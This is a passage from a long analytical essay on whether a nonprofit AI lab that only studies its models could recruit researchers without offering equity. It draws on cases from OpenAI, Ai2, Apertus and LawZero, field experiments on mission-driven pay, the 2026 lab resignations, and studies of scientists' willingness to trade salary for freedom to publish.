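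Metz (2018) brought these figures to wide attention in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, but cautioned that they might understate what such researchers could earn, because a nonprofit can't offer stock options. *A.I. researchers are making more than $1 million*, a LessWrong post about the report, makes the opposite point, that OpenAI might have raised its salaries to make up for the lack of options.

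Sutskever supported the first view. According to Teslarati, he said that he and others had turned down offers worth several times what they accepted at OpenAI. OpenAI therefore seems to have hired its best-known scientist for much less than he could have earned elsewhere, even though it paid him a great deal.

High pay didn't reliably keep people. Two of the three best-paid researchers left in 2017, while Brockman, who earned the least of the six, stayed. OpenAI also lost Andrej Karpathy to its largest early donor, Elon Musk. OpenAI recounts in *The truth Elon left out*, written during the lawsuit, that Musk asked it to send a team to help with Tesla's self-driving software and then hired Karpathy from that team.

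### Staff or computers?

In 2016, OpenAI spent 63% of its budget on pay and 21% on cloud computing. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million* concluded that anyone who wanted top AI talent should set aside most of their budget for wages, but that advice was soon out of date.

OpenAI's spending rose from $11.2 million in 2016 to $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018, according to Siviq. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever wrote that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Musk said, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." The nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from other donors, according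 to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024).

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, and estimated that it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and talented people. Investors and employees could earn a limited return, which would let the company offer "startup-like equity." Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, puts the limit for investors at 100 times their investment. The robotics, game-playing, language, safety and policy teams moved to the company, while the nonprofit kept educational programs and some policy work.

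OpenAI had about 100 staff at the time. Paying each of them $1 million a year would have cost about $100 million, which was roughly twice the nonprofit's 2018 budget but a tenth of the $1 billion that Microsoft invested four months after the announcement. A few donors might have covered that payroll, but paying for the computers as well would have taken a government or one of the world's richest people.

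OpenAI's conversion is weak evidence that a nonprofit can't staff large-model training. Just before it, OpenAI's researchers had built GPT-2, then one of the most capable language models in the world. The investors who paid for computers wanted a return, and offering one also let OpenAI share some of it with staff.

But pay mattered too, since Altman had wanted startup-like compensation from the beginning. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the same two reasons, raising capital and keeping talent, for a later reorganization that replaced limited returns with ordinary stock. Competition for researchers is also much tougher now. Sutskever's $1.9 million pay made headlines in 2018, but by 2025 an ordinary research scientist at a frontier lab could probably get about $1 million a year.

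### Ai2's pay

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014. Its main language models are called Olmo. Most developers of open models release only the finished weights, the numbers that determine what a model does, but Ai2 also releases the training data and code so that others can study how it made the models.

Ai2 is large for an AI nonprofit, with about 200 staff in early 2026. Its spending rose from $43.6 million in 2021 to $145.4 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, and donations and grants supplied nearly all its revenue.

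Ai2's advertised salaries are modest. Its *Senior Research Engineer, Olmo + Molmo* job, which involves training its main models, pays $174,240 to $261,360 plus a bonus. The top of that range is below METR's minimum for research staff. The *Research Scientist, Asta* job, for work on an AI system that helps scientists, pays nearly the same. The *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* job, a postdoctoral position, pays $159,650, which is very good for a postdoc.

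Senior people at Ai2 earn far more than the advertised salaries. Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo, received $370,817 in 2021 and $633,225 in 2023. Matthew Peters, a senior research scientist, received $673,613 in 2022. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, received $2.08 million in 2024. Some of these totals may include one-time payments, but Ai2 has paid several researchers more than the highest salary METR advertises.

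### Why did the Olmo team leave?

Yejin Choi, one of Ai2's best-paid research leaders, had moved to Stanford by early 2025. The larger departures began in March 2026, when Farhadi stepped down. Within weeks, Microsoft had hired him, Hajishirzi, Ranjay Krishna (who led Ai2's models for images and text) and Sophie Lebrecht (its chief operating officer), according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*.

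By May, Microsoft had hired six more: Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. According to GeekWire, the group includes the core of the Olmo effort. Ten people are only 5% of Ai2's staff, but a few experienced people do much of the hard work in training a large model, and these ten already knew how to work together.

The public explanations are mostly about computing power and funding. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work at the frontier and that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." The board also had to consider whether trying to keep up was a good use of charitable money. Ai2 has a $152 million grant from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia for open scientific models, but over five years that comes to about $30 million a year, compared with the $34 billion OpenAI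 spent in 2025.

Ai2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, was also changing how it funded the institute. The $3.1 billion foundation, which Allen had left instructions to create, was replacing Ai2's overall annual budget with proposal-based funding. People who knew the situation told GeekWire that the fund was likely to favor practical uses of AI over general open models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's work and mission remained the same. All of Ai2's programs for 2026 already had full funding, so researchers weren't leaving because of a budget crisis. But someone who had spent years on Olmo could reasonably doubt that there would be money for a much larger version.

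None of these accounts names pay as the main reason, though people rarely do so in public. Microsoft's stock is easy to sell, and its offers were probably well above what Ai2 paid. The professors could also keep their posts at the University of Washington, which made the move less risky. Ai2 could perhaps have matched a few of the offers, but that wouldn't have given Farhadi the computing power he wanted.

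Departures can also lead to more departures. Suppose a company offers a researcher $620,000 a year more than Ai2 does, and she values everything else about Ai2 at $650,000 a year, including $100,000 for working with particular colleagues. She stays at first, but if those colleagues leave, the rest is worth only $550,000 to her, so she leaves too.

Nathan Lambert left Ai2 around the middle of 2026 after leading much of its post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. In *Farewell Ai2*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he wrote that he wanted a fresh start and planned to keep working on open models. He had nearly taken an industry job and wrote that he felt the financial pull himself. He also worried that fully open post-training methods were as far behind those of the leading labs as they had ever been.

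Lambert's career suggests that an organization without equity can recruit good people before they are well known. By his own account, he was almost unknown when he joined Ai2 in October 2023. There he helped lead Tülu 3, a project that named a now common method of training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. He thinks he rose quickly partly because more senior scientists had gone to closed labs. People cost less to hire at that stage, but they get better offers once their work makes them known.

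### Ai2 since the departures

Ai2 has kept building models. Its advertisement for an engineer to train Olmo mentions a computing cluster that came online around the beginning of May. In August, Ai2 announced a partnership with the model-sharing company Hugging Face, while Peter Clark was still interim chief executive, according to Ai2. In October, it released new software for training large models.

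Some of Ai2's latest work is much smaller in scale or more applied. In November it released Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The largest is about a twelfth the size of Olmo 3, Ai2's main model of 2025. That month Google also gave Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change (Bishop 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). The climate project fits the expected turn toward practical uses, although Ai2 had worked on climate before.

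Olmicro may be a better guide to what a lab that only studies models could do. Ai2 designed it so that researchers can watch abilities develop during training and compare models of different sizes. This work takes far less computing power than competing with Google, and probably a smaller team. But some abilities appear only in larger models, so a lab that wants to learn from the most capable systems can't rely on small ones.

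### Apertus: a large model on public salaries

In September 2025, ETH Zurich, its sister university EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a fully open language model. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in more than 1,000 languages.

The team included professors, doctoral students, postdocs and engineers, and more than 100 people signed the technical report. Swiss public universities pay on published scales, and a doctoral student typically earns less than 100,000 francs a year. That is generous by American university standards but far less than frontier labs pay, several of which have offices in Zurich.

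For Apertus, the cost of staff can be separated from the cost of computers, because the state had already bought the Alps supercomputer, with more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The universities therefore didn't need investors and could staff the project on ordinary academic pay. Many of the people would have been at the universities anyway, and working on Apertus gave students experience and publications that would help them get their next job.

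The drawback of staffing a project with doctoral students and postdocs is turnover. Students graduate and postdocs' contracts end, so a university team loses many of its members within a few years even if no company tries to hire them. This is manageable when a model takes a year or two to build, but it would be harder for a lab that planned to spend a decade working out what its models had learned.

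Volunteers and borrowed staff have produced large models. More than 1,000 researchers contributed to BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022, and most of them kept their usual jobs. However, the startup Hugging Face coordinated the project, and its employees could hold equity.

### LawZero's first team

Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, launched LawZero in June 2025 with about 15 researchers and roughly $30 million from donors. It grew out of Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded, so it could recruit local people who already knew him. Few other new nonprofits could do the same. He has since urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs.

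LawZero wants to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own. Its plan is closer to Olah's microscope AI than those of the other organizations here. Bengio said at the launch that LawZero would start from existing open models, show that the method works, and then try to persuade donors, governments or companies to pay for training a frontier model. This lets LawZero put off hiring the large engineering team it would need to train such a model from scratch.

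Little information is public about what LawZero pays or who has left. Bengio expected the first $30 million to last about 18 months, which is $20 million a year, or $1.3 million for each of the original researchers. If LawZero had paid each of them $1 million a year, their salaries would have taken $15 million of that, leaving $5 million for computers and everyone else. It could probably match a frontier lab's offer to a few people, but not to the whole team.

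### How far behind the frontier?

GPT-2 was at or near the frontier when OpenAI announced it in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than four times as many as BERT, Google's best-known language model at the time.

Ai2 and the Swiss universities were much further behind. Ai2 (2025) describes Olmo 2 32B, from March 2025, as the first fully open model to beat two of OpenAI's cheaper models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini, the newer of the two, was already eight months old. Ai2 also released Tülu 3 405B that year, but Meta had trained the base model and Ai2 did only the post-training. Ai2 announced the successor to Olmo 2 in *Olmo 3* that November. At the time, Lambert himself thought Ai2's models trailed the best ones, even those of similar size.

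A common rule estimates the computing power used in training as six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token:

- Olmo 3 32B: 6 × 32 billion × about 6 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations
- Apertus 70B: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at roughly 3 to 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Apertus therefore used 1% to 2% as much computation as those runs, and Olmo 3 used less than half of 1%. Ai2 and the universities were able to staff projects of this size. A run 100 times larger needs more specialists, especially engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips working together, and no organization without equity has yet had to hire for one.

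### Differences from a study-only lab

Four organizations are too few to support a general rule, and they are not a random sample. A nonprofit that tried and failed to hire a training team would probably never have released a model or attracted press coverage. Three of the four also had unusual help: OpenAI's founders had stock in other companies, Ai2 had Allen's fortune, and LawZero had Bengio.

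None of these organizations builds models only to study them. OpenAI sometimes released its models and eventually sold access to them. Bengio hopes that LawZero's system will one day check the behavior of other AI agents, which would mean deploying it. Ai2 and the Swiss universities give their models away.

Releasing models probably helps with recruiting, because researchers can show future employers what they built and see others use it. Lambert was delighted to find many graduate students building on Olmo when he visited a university. Release also gives the lab free research. Outside researchers have used Ai2's models to find gaps in medical knowledge and trace where a model's reasoning comes from, and Lambert thinks Ai2 could never have answered all the interesting questions itself. A lab that kept its models private would have to hire people to do that work or bring in outsiders to study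 the models under its control.

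## Will researchers accept less pay for a mission?

Some AI researchers will take a large pay cut for work they believe in, but probably not many, and frontier labs compete for the same people with missions of their own. Field experiments outside AI show that workers often accept less money when they think an employer does some good. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI researchers, so the evidence about them comes mostly from which labs they join, stay at and leave.

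### Does higher pay attract the wrong people?

A nonprofit that wants to raise salaries may worry about attracting people who care only about money. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) tested this in Mexico, where the government was hiring community development workers. Randomly chosen recruitment sites advertised the job at 5,000 pesos a month (about $400 at the time), and the rest advertised it at 3,750 pesos. The sample was 1,920 people from 113 schools in 106 localities, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*.

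Applicants took tests of intelligence, personality and interest in public service. The higher wage attracted more able people, who were no less motivated. It also made people more likely to accept an offer. Many refused jobs that were far away or in worse municipalities, but higher pay partly offset this.

Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that raising pay by 1% brings in about 2% more workers. At that rate, a nonprofit that pays 100 people $450,000 each would have to raise pay by 0.5% to hire one more. That hire would cost about $677,000, including the raises for the other 100.

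The Mexican estimate also provides a rough check on the invented figures used earlier. In that example, raising a nonprofit's salary from $450,000 to $670,000 multiplied the number of willing researchers by 4.6 if their tastes varied less and by 2.1 if they varied more. Applying the Mexican estimate to the same raise gives 2.2. If AI researchers respond to pay roughly as Mexican job seekers do, which is a big assumption, the example with more varied tastes is the better guide.

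In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) varied the recruiting message instead of the pay. Zambia was recruiting roughly 300 people for a new kind of health job. Posters emphasized career prospects in half of 48 districts and service to the community in the other half. The career posters attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but this difference appeared only among the less talented. The extra applicants who were good enough to hire were as public-spirited as the others and did better work. Child malnutrition fell by 25% in the areas they served. They were also just as likely to stay for 18 months, according to an earlier version of the study (Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee, 2014).

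The Zambian result depends on careful selection. If the health ministry had hired applicants at random, the career posters would have given it a less public-spirited workforce.

The economist Erika Deserranno got a less encouraging result in Uganda, where a nonprofit was recruiting for a new health job in villages. She varied what candidates heard about the likely earnings. Candidates who expected higher earnings assumed that the job did less for the community, and the most public-spirited people, who tended to stay longer and perform better once hired, were less likely to apply. The job was unfamiliar, so candidates used the pay to guess what kind of job it was. Researchers might do the same with a new study-only lab and take a $1.4 million offer as a sign that it is another AI startup. METR is known well enough that it could probably double its salaries without anyone mistaking its purpose.

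### How much less will people accept?

The Mexican and Zambian experiments show who applies, but not how much pay people will give up for a mission. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) measured this directly by recruiting workers for short jobs on two online marketplaces, Mechanical Turk and Elance. Randomly chosen workers received information about the employer's social responsibility, and every worker stated the pay they would accept.

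In the second experiment, the information reduced wage bids by 44%. In the first, Burbano found only a slight effect on average but a clear one among the best performers, who asked for more money than other workers only when they didn't have the information. The most able people therefore responded most to the mission, which is the opposite of what the Roy model would lead a university to fear.

Economists set up their own data-entry business in the United States and varied the hourly wage and whether they told job seekers about its charitable side. Telling them raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% higher wage did. The people this information attracted were also more productive.

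A discount of 44% would be enormous in AI research. It would reduce the lab offer in the earlier example from $1.07 million to about $600,000, which is still $150,000 more than the nonprofit pays. But there are good reasons to expect a smaller discount:

- Giving up 44% of a $100 job costs $44, once. Giving up 44% of the lab offer costs $471,000 every year.
- The online workers compared an employer that had a social purpose with one they knew nothing about. A researcher with an offer from Anthropic would be comparing two missions.
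- The best online workers gave up a small premium for their skill. The best AI researchers would be giving up millions.

There is also reason to expect researchers to accept a larger pay cut at a safety nonprofit. A social responsibility message describes something the employer does besides its main work, whereas at a safety nonprofit the mission is the job itself. Some AI researchers think their work could affect whether humanity survives, so a percentage from a data-entry experiment is a poor guide to how much pay they would give up.

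The finding most likely to carry over is that good pay and motivation can go together. A nonprofit probably doesn't need to keep salaries low to protect its culture, as long as it selects people carefully and candidates already understand what it does.

### Who stays at frontier labs?

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, calculated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. OpenAI was larger and had more engineers to lose, but size alone can't explain that ratio.

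These figures suggest that pay isn't the only thing that keeps staff, because Meta kept the fewest people even though it pays in stock they can sell as soon as it vests. They don't show that Anthropic's mission kept its staff, because Anthropic's shares were also rising quickly and anyone who left would lose unvested stock. Fast-growing companies also offer quick promotion.

Even Anthropic's retention rate would be a problem for a study-only lab. If 80% of staff stayed through each two-year period, only about a third of the original team would remain after ten years. At Meta's rate, about a tenth would remain.

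Refusing a larger offer seems like better evidence of motivation. When Meta was recruiting in 2025, Amodei said that many Anthropic employees had turned it down and that some wouldn't even talk to Zuckerberg. But they were choosing between two packages of stock. Suppose one of them kept $4 million of Anthropic stock, granted in March 2025, and refused $10 million from Meta. At the listing, her Anthropic stock would have been worth tens of millions of dollars. She may well have stayed for the mission, but staying would also have made her much richer.

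Refusals can also be temporary. Andrew Tulloch turned down Meta's reported $1.5 billion package in the summer of 2025, then joined Meta that October.

Many of the best-known moves of 2026 were from one frontier lab to another. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese article about the competition for talent, lists several. Andrej Karpathy joined Anthropic in May, and two of the scientists behind AlphaFold 3 followed John Jumper from Google to Anthropic. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab on July 27, citing exhaustion, and two days later news came out that she was joining OpenAI to lead research on AI that improves itself. By then, Thinking Machines had lost four co-founders within a year.

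Neither pay nor mission fully explains these moves. Kahn (2026), in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, notes that Google's models had lost their top places in the rankings and that Google was releasing new ones more slowly than Anthropic and OpenAI. Ambitious researchers may simply want to work wherever progress is fastest, and a nonprofit usually can't offer them that.

### Amodei's warning about money

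In August 2026 several outlets reported that Amodei was worried about newer employees joining Anthropic for the money. The report first appeared in an August 3 Axios article about the competition for AI researchers, according to 新浪网's *Anthropic CEO担忧曝光* (2026). Axios repeated it three weeks later in Mills (2026), *Scoop*, which attributes it to an unnamed "source familiar" and says that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

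Other reports state the warning more strongly. 凤凰网 presents it as a direct quote from Amodei to staff. The headline of Landymore (2026), *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, is a joke, and the article's summary says only that he is "reportedly concerned." The claim therefore rests on a secondhand account of one executive's impression, with no supporting figures.

The concern is still plausible. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold in two years, and by the summer of 2026 most candidates knew the company might go public. People who joined in 2022 were taking a risk on a small company with an unusual purpose, but by 2026 a new hire could expect to do well financially whether or not she cared about that purpose.

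Anthropic tries to identify such people in a culture interview. One applicant told Mills that the interviewer asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had admitted they would be unhappy and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Two former employees said the question was new, though posts on Blind suggest candidates were getting it in 2025.

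Interview questions are a weak test of commitment to the mission because candidates can prepare for them. Some pay thousands of dollars for private coaching or practice interviews with engineers from top AI companies. A nonprofit's lower salary is a better test, since a researcher who turns down $1.07 million for $450,000 is very unlikely to be there for the money. But, as before, it is hard to know whether she really had the other offer.

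Anthropic lost government contracts because it refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology. But its Claude app then rose to first place in the American app store, and Mills points out that such decisions may not have cost the company money overall. People who believe in a mission sacrifice very little for it when the mission also helps sell products.

### The resignations of 2026

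Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, about ten weeks before the company went public. Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that he had changed companies in search of a more cautious approach. He concluded that neither was acting responsibly and left the industry.

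Coxon had joined Anthropic that year. If his stock had the standard one-year cliff, none of it had vested when he left, just before it became easy to sell. He is a clear case of someone who gave up money for his beliefs.

His post announcing the decision spread widely. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention to AI risk, which grew when the chief executives of frontier labs called for a slowdown. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that this time important people who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed that the companies might be racing toward catastrophe.

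David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, according to Digital Market Reports.

These resignations did little for organizations without equity. METR gained Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, but Coxon didn't join any such organization. Researchers who dislike a frontier lab enough to leave it don't necessarily want another job in AI.

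### Is it better to work inside a lab or outside?

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio published an open letter asking researchers at frontier labs, many of whom he had trained or influenced, to leave if they prioritize safety (Bengio, 2026). He argues that the labs' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He doesn't expect governments to regulate in time, and he rejects the argument that each company or country must win the race because the others would be worse.

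Bengio offers LawZero as an alternative. He writes that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, nearly seven times its initial funding, and that it now lacks time "and people like you." METR's leaders have also said they can find money more easily than staff.

He also concedes that there are "real reasons" to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. Many safety researchers think they do more good inside. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped between leaving their work to less conscientious people and possibly taking part in enormous harm by continuing.

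Whether a researcher should leave a lab for a nonprofit depends a great deal on who would replace her. Suppose her safety work at the lab is worth 100 and her replacement's would be worth 80, so she adds 20 by staying. Her work at the nonprofit might be worth only 50, because she would have weaker models and less influence over what companies release. If nobody else would fill the nonprofit post, she would still add more by moving, 50 rather than 20. But if the lab wouldn't replace her, she would add 100 by staying.

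Bengio's argument also changes the sum. If her work helps the lab ship its next model sooner, and she thinks that's harmful, part of the 100 counts against the lab. Two researchers who agree about the dangers of AI can therefore disagree about where to work, because one thinks safety research restrains the labs and the other thinks it speeds them up.

Influence is probably the best reason for a researcher to stay at an AI company. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers who are reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic from within, challenging executives and influencing policy. According to *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026), any deal the companies strike with each other or with Washington will have to satisfy these researchers. They are few and hard to replace, and their power comes partly from the threat to leave. An ordinary safety researcher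 has much less influence.

She may also be taking a risk by speaking up. In October, three former safety researchers accused OpenAI of firing them for warning about the dangers of AI. OpenAI denied it, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports.

A researcher can also stay at the lab and donate. Amodei has pledged to donate 80% of his wealth. In the earlier example, a researcher earns $620,000 a year more at the lab than at the nonprofit, after discounts. Donating all of it would fund a nonprofit researcher at $450,000 and leave $170,000 for other costs. So the people most devoted to the mission have a respectable reason to keep the lab job. The argument is weaker if nonprofits are short of people rather than money, and METR doesn't accept money from lab employees.

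### Refusing to deploy as a mission

Unlike a frontier lab, a study-only lab can commit that nobody will sell or release the models its researchers build. This could matter a great deal to a researcher who accepts Bengio's argument, because she may suspect that her best work at a frontier lab makes a dangerous product easier to sell.

Frontier labs can copy most of a nonprofit's other attractions, but they can't copy this commitment without giving up their business. Amodei encourages other companies to copy Anthropic's responsible practices. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of one, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After about five times, he says, the other company gets sick of hearing it and adopts the practice. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, reports that he sees this as a way to counter competition that pushes safety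 aside. If this works, the labs will become more responsible, and a nonprofit will find it harder to stand out by being careful.

Amodei wrote in November that a pause in AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable," but that Anthropic would stop if it concluded it couldn't build AI safely. A researcher who trusts that promise gets some of what a study-only lab offers and keeps her stock, but a skeptical one has to ask who would decide whether to stop, and how many of those people would lose a lot of money by stopping.

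The commitment would also put some people off. Researchers who want to make widely used models safer may see little point in studying ones that nobody uses. Others may object to the training itself. A study-only lab would need people with pre-training skills like Coxon's, but someone who thinks building larger models is reckless may not be reassured by a promise to keep them private. Thieves could steal the models, and published findings could help other companies build stronger ones.

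Candidates would also want to know whether the commitment will last. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a company to raise money, so a promise in a founding document may not persuade people who watched that happen. Staff who expect the mission to change have less reason to accept a lower salary for it, as Besley and Ghatak's model suggests. A study-only lab could make its promise more credible by giving an outside body the power to enforce it.

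Nobody knows how many researchers would take a pay cut in return for a promise never to deploy, but a funder could find out fairly cheaply before building the lab. It could adapt Burbano's design by sending several hundred qualified researchers the same job description, adding the promise to a randomly chosen half of the copies, and asking each researcher for the lowest salary they would accept. People may accept less in a survey than they would in a real contract, so the lab might have to pay more than the answers suggest.

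## Will researchers accept less pay for freedom to choose and publish their work?

Many scientists will accept a lower salary for a job that lets them publish, but the discount found in the best study would cover less than half of the pay gap in AI. In that study, employers that allowed publishing in the late 1990s offered biologists about 25% less than employers that forbade it. Some scientists won't give up publishing at any salary, while others would give it up for no extra pay. Freedom to publish would also be less of an advantage for a study-only lab, because frontier labs already let some researchers publish and the study-only lab would have to keep some of its own findings secret.

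### What biologists gave up to publish

People looking for their first permanent job often get several offers at once. The economist Scott Stern realized that these offers show what different employers will pay the same person. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999), he surveyed biologists, mostly postdocs, who were about to choose a job. He excluded jobs that didn't involve research and people with only one offer, leaving 66 biologists with 166 offers. The average salary was a little over $60,000.

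When Stern compared all the job offers together, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 3% more than jobs that didn't, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When he compared only offers to the same person, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25% less. The 2004 journal version reached the same conclusion.

The first comparison hides the discount because the most able scientists are offered more pay for every kind of job and are also more likely to get offers from employers that allow publishing. The table shows how this could happen, using two invented biologists with four offers each.

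| | Offers that allow publishing | Offers that forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger biologist | three at $67,500 | one at $90,000 |
| Weaker biologist | one at $37,500 | three at $50,000 |
| Average | $60,000 | $60,000 |

Each biologist would give up 25% of her pay to publish, but the averages are identical.

The 25% discount remained when Stern accounted for bonuses, stock options, promotion prospects and the type of employer. When he left out universities, it shrank and was only marginally significant. The bigger weakness is that more than 90% of the offers allowed publishing. Stern had salary data for 123 offers, so the estimate depends on at most about a dozen that forbade it.

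Biologists may also have valued publishing at more than the 25% of pay they gave up. Companies can profit from letting scientists publish, because it helps them keep up with new discoveries, and they may share some of that profit with their staff.

The results for freedom to choose projects are weaker. Jobs that let biologists continue their postdoctoral research also paid less, but the difference was no longer statistically clear once Stern accounted for the type of employer. When he asked biologists to rank their offers by flexibility in choosing projects, only 16 of 53 ranked the best-paid job first. They had an average of 2.5 offers each, so chance would have produced about 21. The best-paid jobs therefore seem to have offered somewhat less freedom.

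In the earlier example, 25% of the frontier lab's offer is about $268,000, while the whole pay gap is $620,000, or 58% of that offer. If publishing were the nonprofit's only attraction, it would have to pay about $800,000, or more if the frontier lab allowed some publishing.

### How much the price of publishing varies

Stern's figure is an average, but a small lab is more interested in the people who care most. In *The Price of Silence*, Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach, who study scientists' careers, directly measured each person's price for giving up publishing. They asked 1,400 young life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industry jobs that differed only in how much they could publish. A scientist who wanted $100,000 with publishing and $125,000 without it, for example, would have a price of $25,000.

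*Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014) reports results for more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering. Some would hardly give up publishing at any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for free. Some of the life scientists even saw publishing as a burden, and Sauermann and Roach point out in a 2011 paper that a company may have to pay such people extra to publish.

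Candidates at top institutions, and those who thought themselves very able, wanted more money than other candidates to give up publishing. They also expected higher pay if they could publish. For example, an ordinary scientist might want $100,000 with publishing and $110,000 without, while an abler one might want $130,000 and $160,000. A lab that allows publishing can hire the abler scientist for $30,000 less than a lab that forbids it, but still has to pay her $30,000 more than her colleague. Freedom to publish therefore helps a lab compete for very good people, even though they still expect higher pay than others.

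An employer can keep its results secret at little cost by hiring researchers who don't care about publishing, but Sauermann and Roach warn that these researchers will tend to be less able. A study-only lab would find it hard to accept less able researchers because its research is so difficult.

A researcher's reason for wanting to publish also matters. If she wants to advance science, she may accept lower pay for as long as she stays. If she wants to show other employers what she can do, she is accepting lower pay now to earn more later, and she will eventually ask for a raise or leave. This second motive seems likely to be common in AI, where Miserocchi and colleagues found that an accepted conference paper can lead to a job at a big technology company. A lab that lets everyone publish will therefore recruit researchers more easily but have more trouble keeping them.

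### Who chooses a university?

Researchers who care most about freedom tend to choose universities. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker "taste for science" than those who preferred academia. The students who preferred industry cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in work closer to a finished product.

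Agarwal and Ohyama (2012), in *Industry or Academia, Basic or Applied?*, found a similar pattern among 7,466 working scientists in US government surveys. The scientists rated the importance of nine job features on a four-point scale. Each extra point for salary lowered the probability of working at a university by 12 percentage points, while each extra point for independence raised it by 10. Contribution to society had about the same effect as independence.

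These scientists already had jobs, so they may have come to value whatever those jobs offered. *Academia or Industry?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2024), a preliminary study, avoids this problem by surveying more than 3,000 science and engineering PhDs during graduate school and again once they had full-time jobs. The preferences they stated as students predicted who would go into industry and who would get a tenure-track post, while their ability did not. Among those who stayed in academia, however, ability strongly predicted who got a tenure-track post.

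A lab that offers freedom should probably recruit first from universities, where many people have already passed up higher pay to choose their own research. Most researchers at frontier labs have made the opposite choice. Some have changed their minds, but if frontier-lab researchers resemble industrial scientists in other fields, they will on average give up less pay for freedom than professors will.

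Agarwal and Ohyama doubt that Stern's discount lasts. They found that university scientists doing basic research started with the lowest pay but had almost caught up with industry by the end of their careers. Within industry, basic and applied scientists earned about the same for most of their careers. Agarwal and Ohyama think basic researchers in industry become more productive because they work with better equipment and alongside applied scientists. But the study compares different people, so higher ability among the basic researchers could hide a discount, as it did in Stern's first comparison.

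Very able PhDs who joined startups earned about 20% less than their peers at established firms, according to ESMT Berlin (2023), which summarizes another study by Roach and Sauermann. They may have accepted lower pay partly for independence, but stock options or the chance to learn how to run a company may also have attracted them.

### What freedom costs the employer

Researchers who can choose their own projects may choose ones that their employer doesn't need. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, model this as a trade-off between creative control and focus. In their model, a scientist can take a practical route, which might move a project to its next stage, or an alternative that she may find more interesting. She chooses for herself at a university, but at a company her manager makes her take the practical route.

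Let R be the pay she would accept if she could always do what she preferred, and z the extra pay she would need to do what she didn't. If α is the probability that she prefers the practical route, then

- university pay = R
- company pay = R + (1 − α) × z

The company pays more because she may dislike the work it gives her, but in return it gets the practical route every time. If that route succeeds with probability p, and success is worth W, control gains the company (1 − α) × p × W. With one scientist at each stage, freedom is therefore the better arrangement when

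z > p × W

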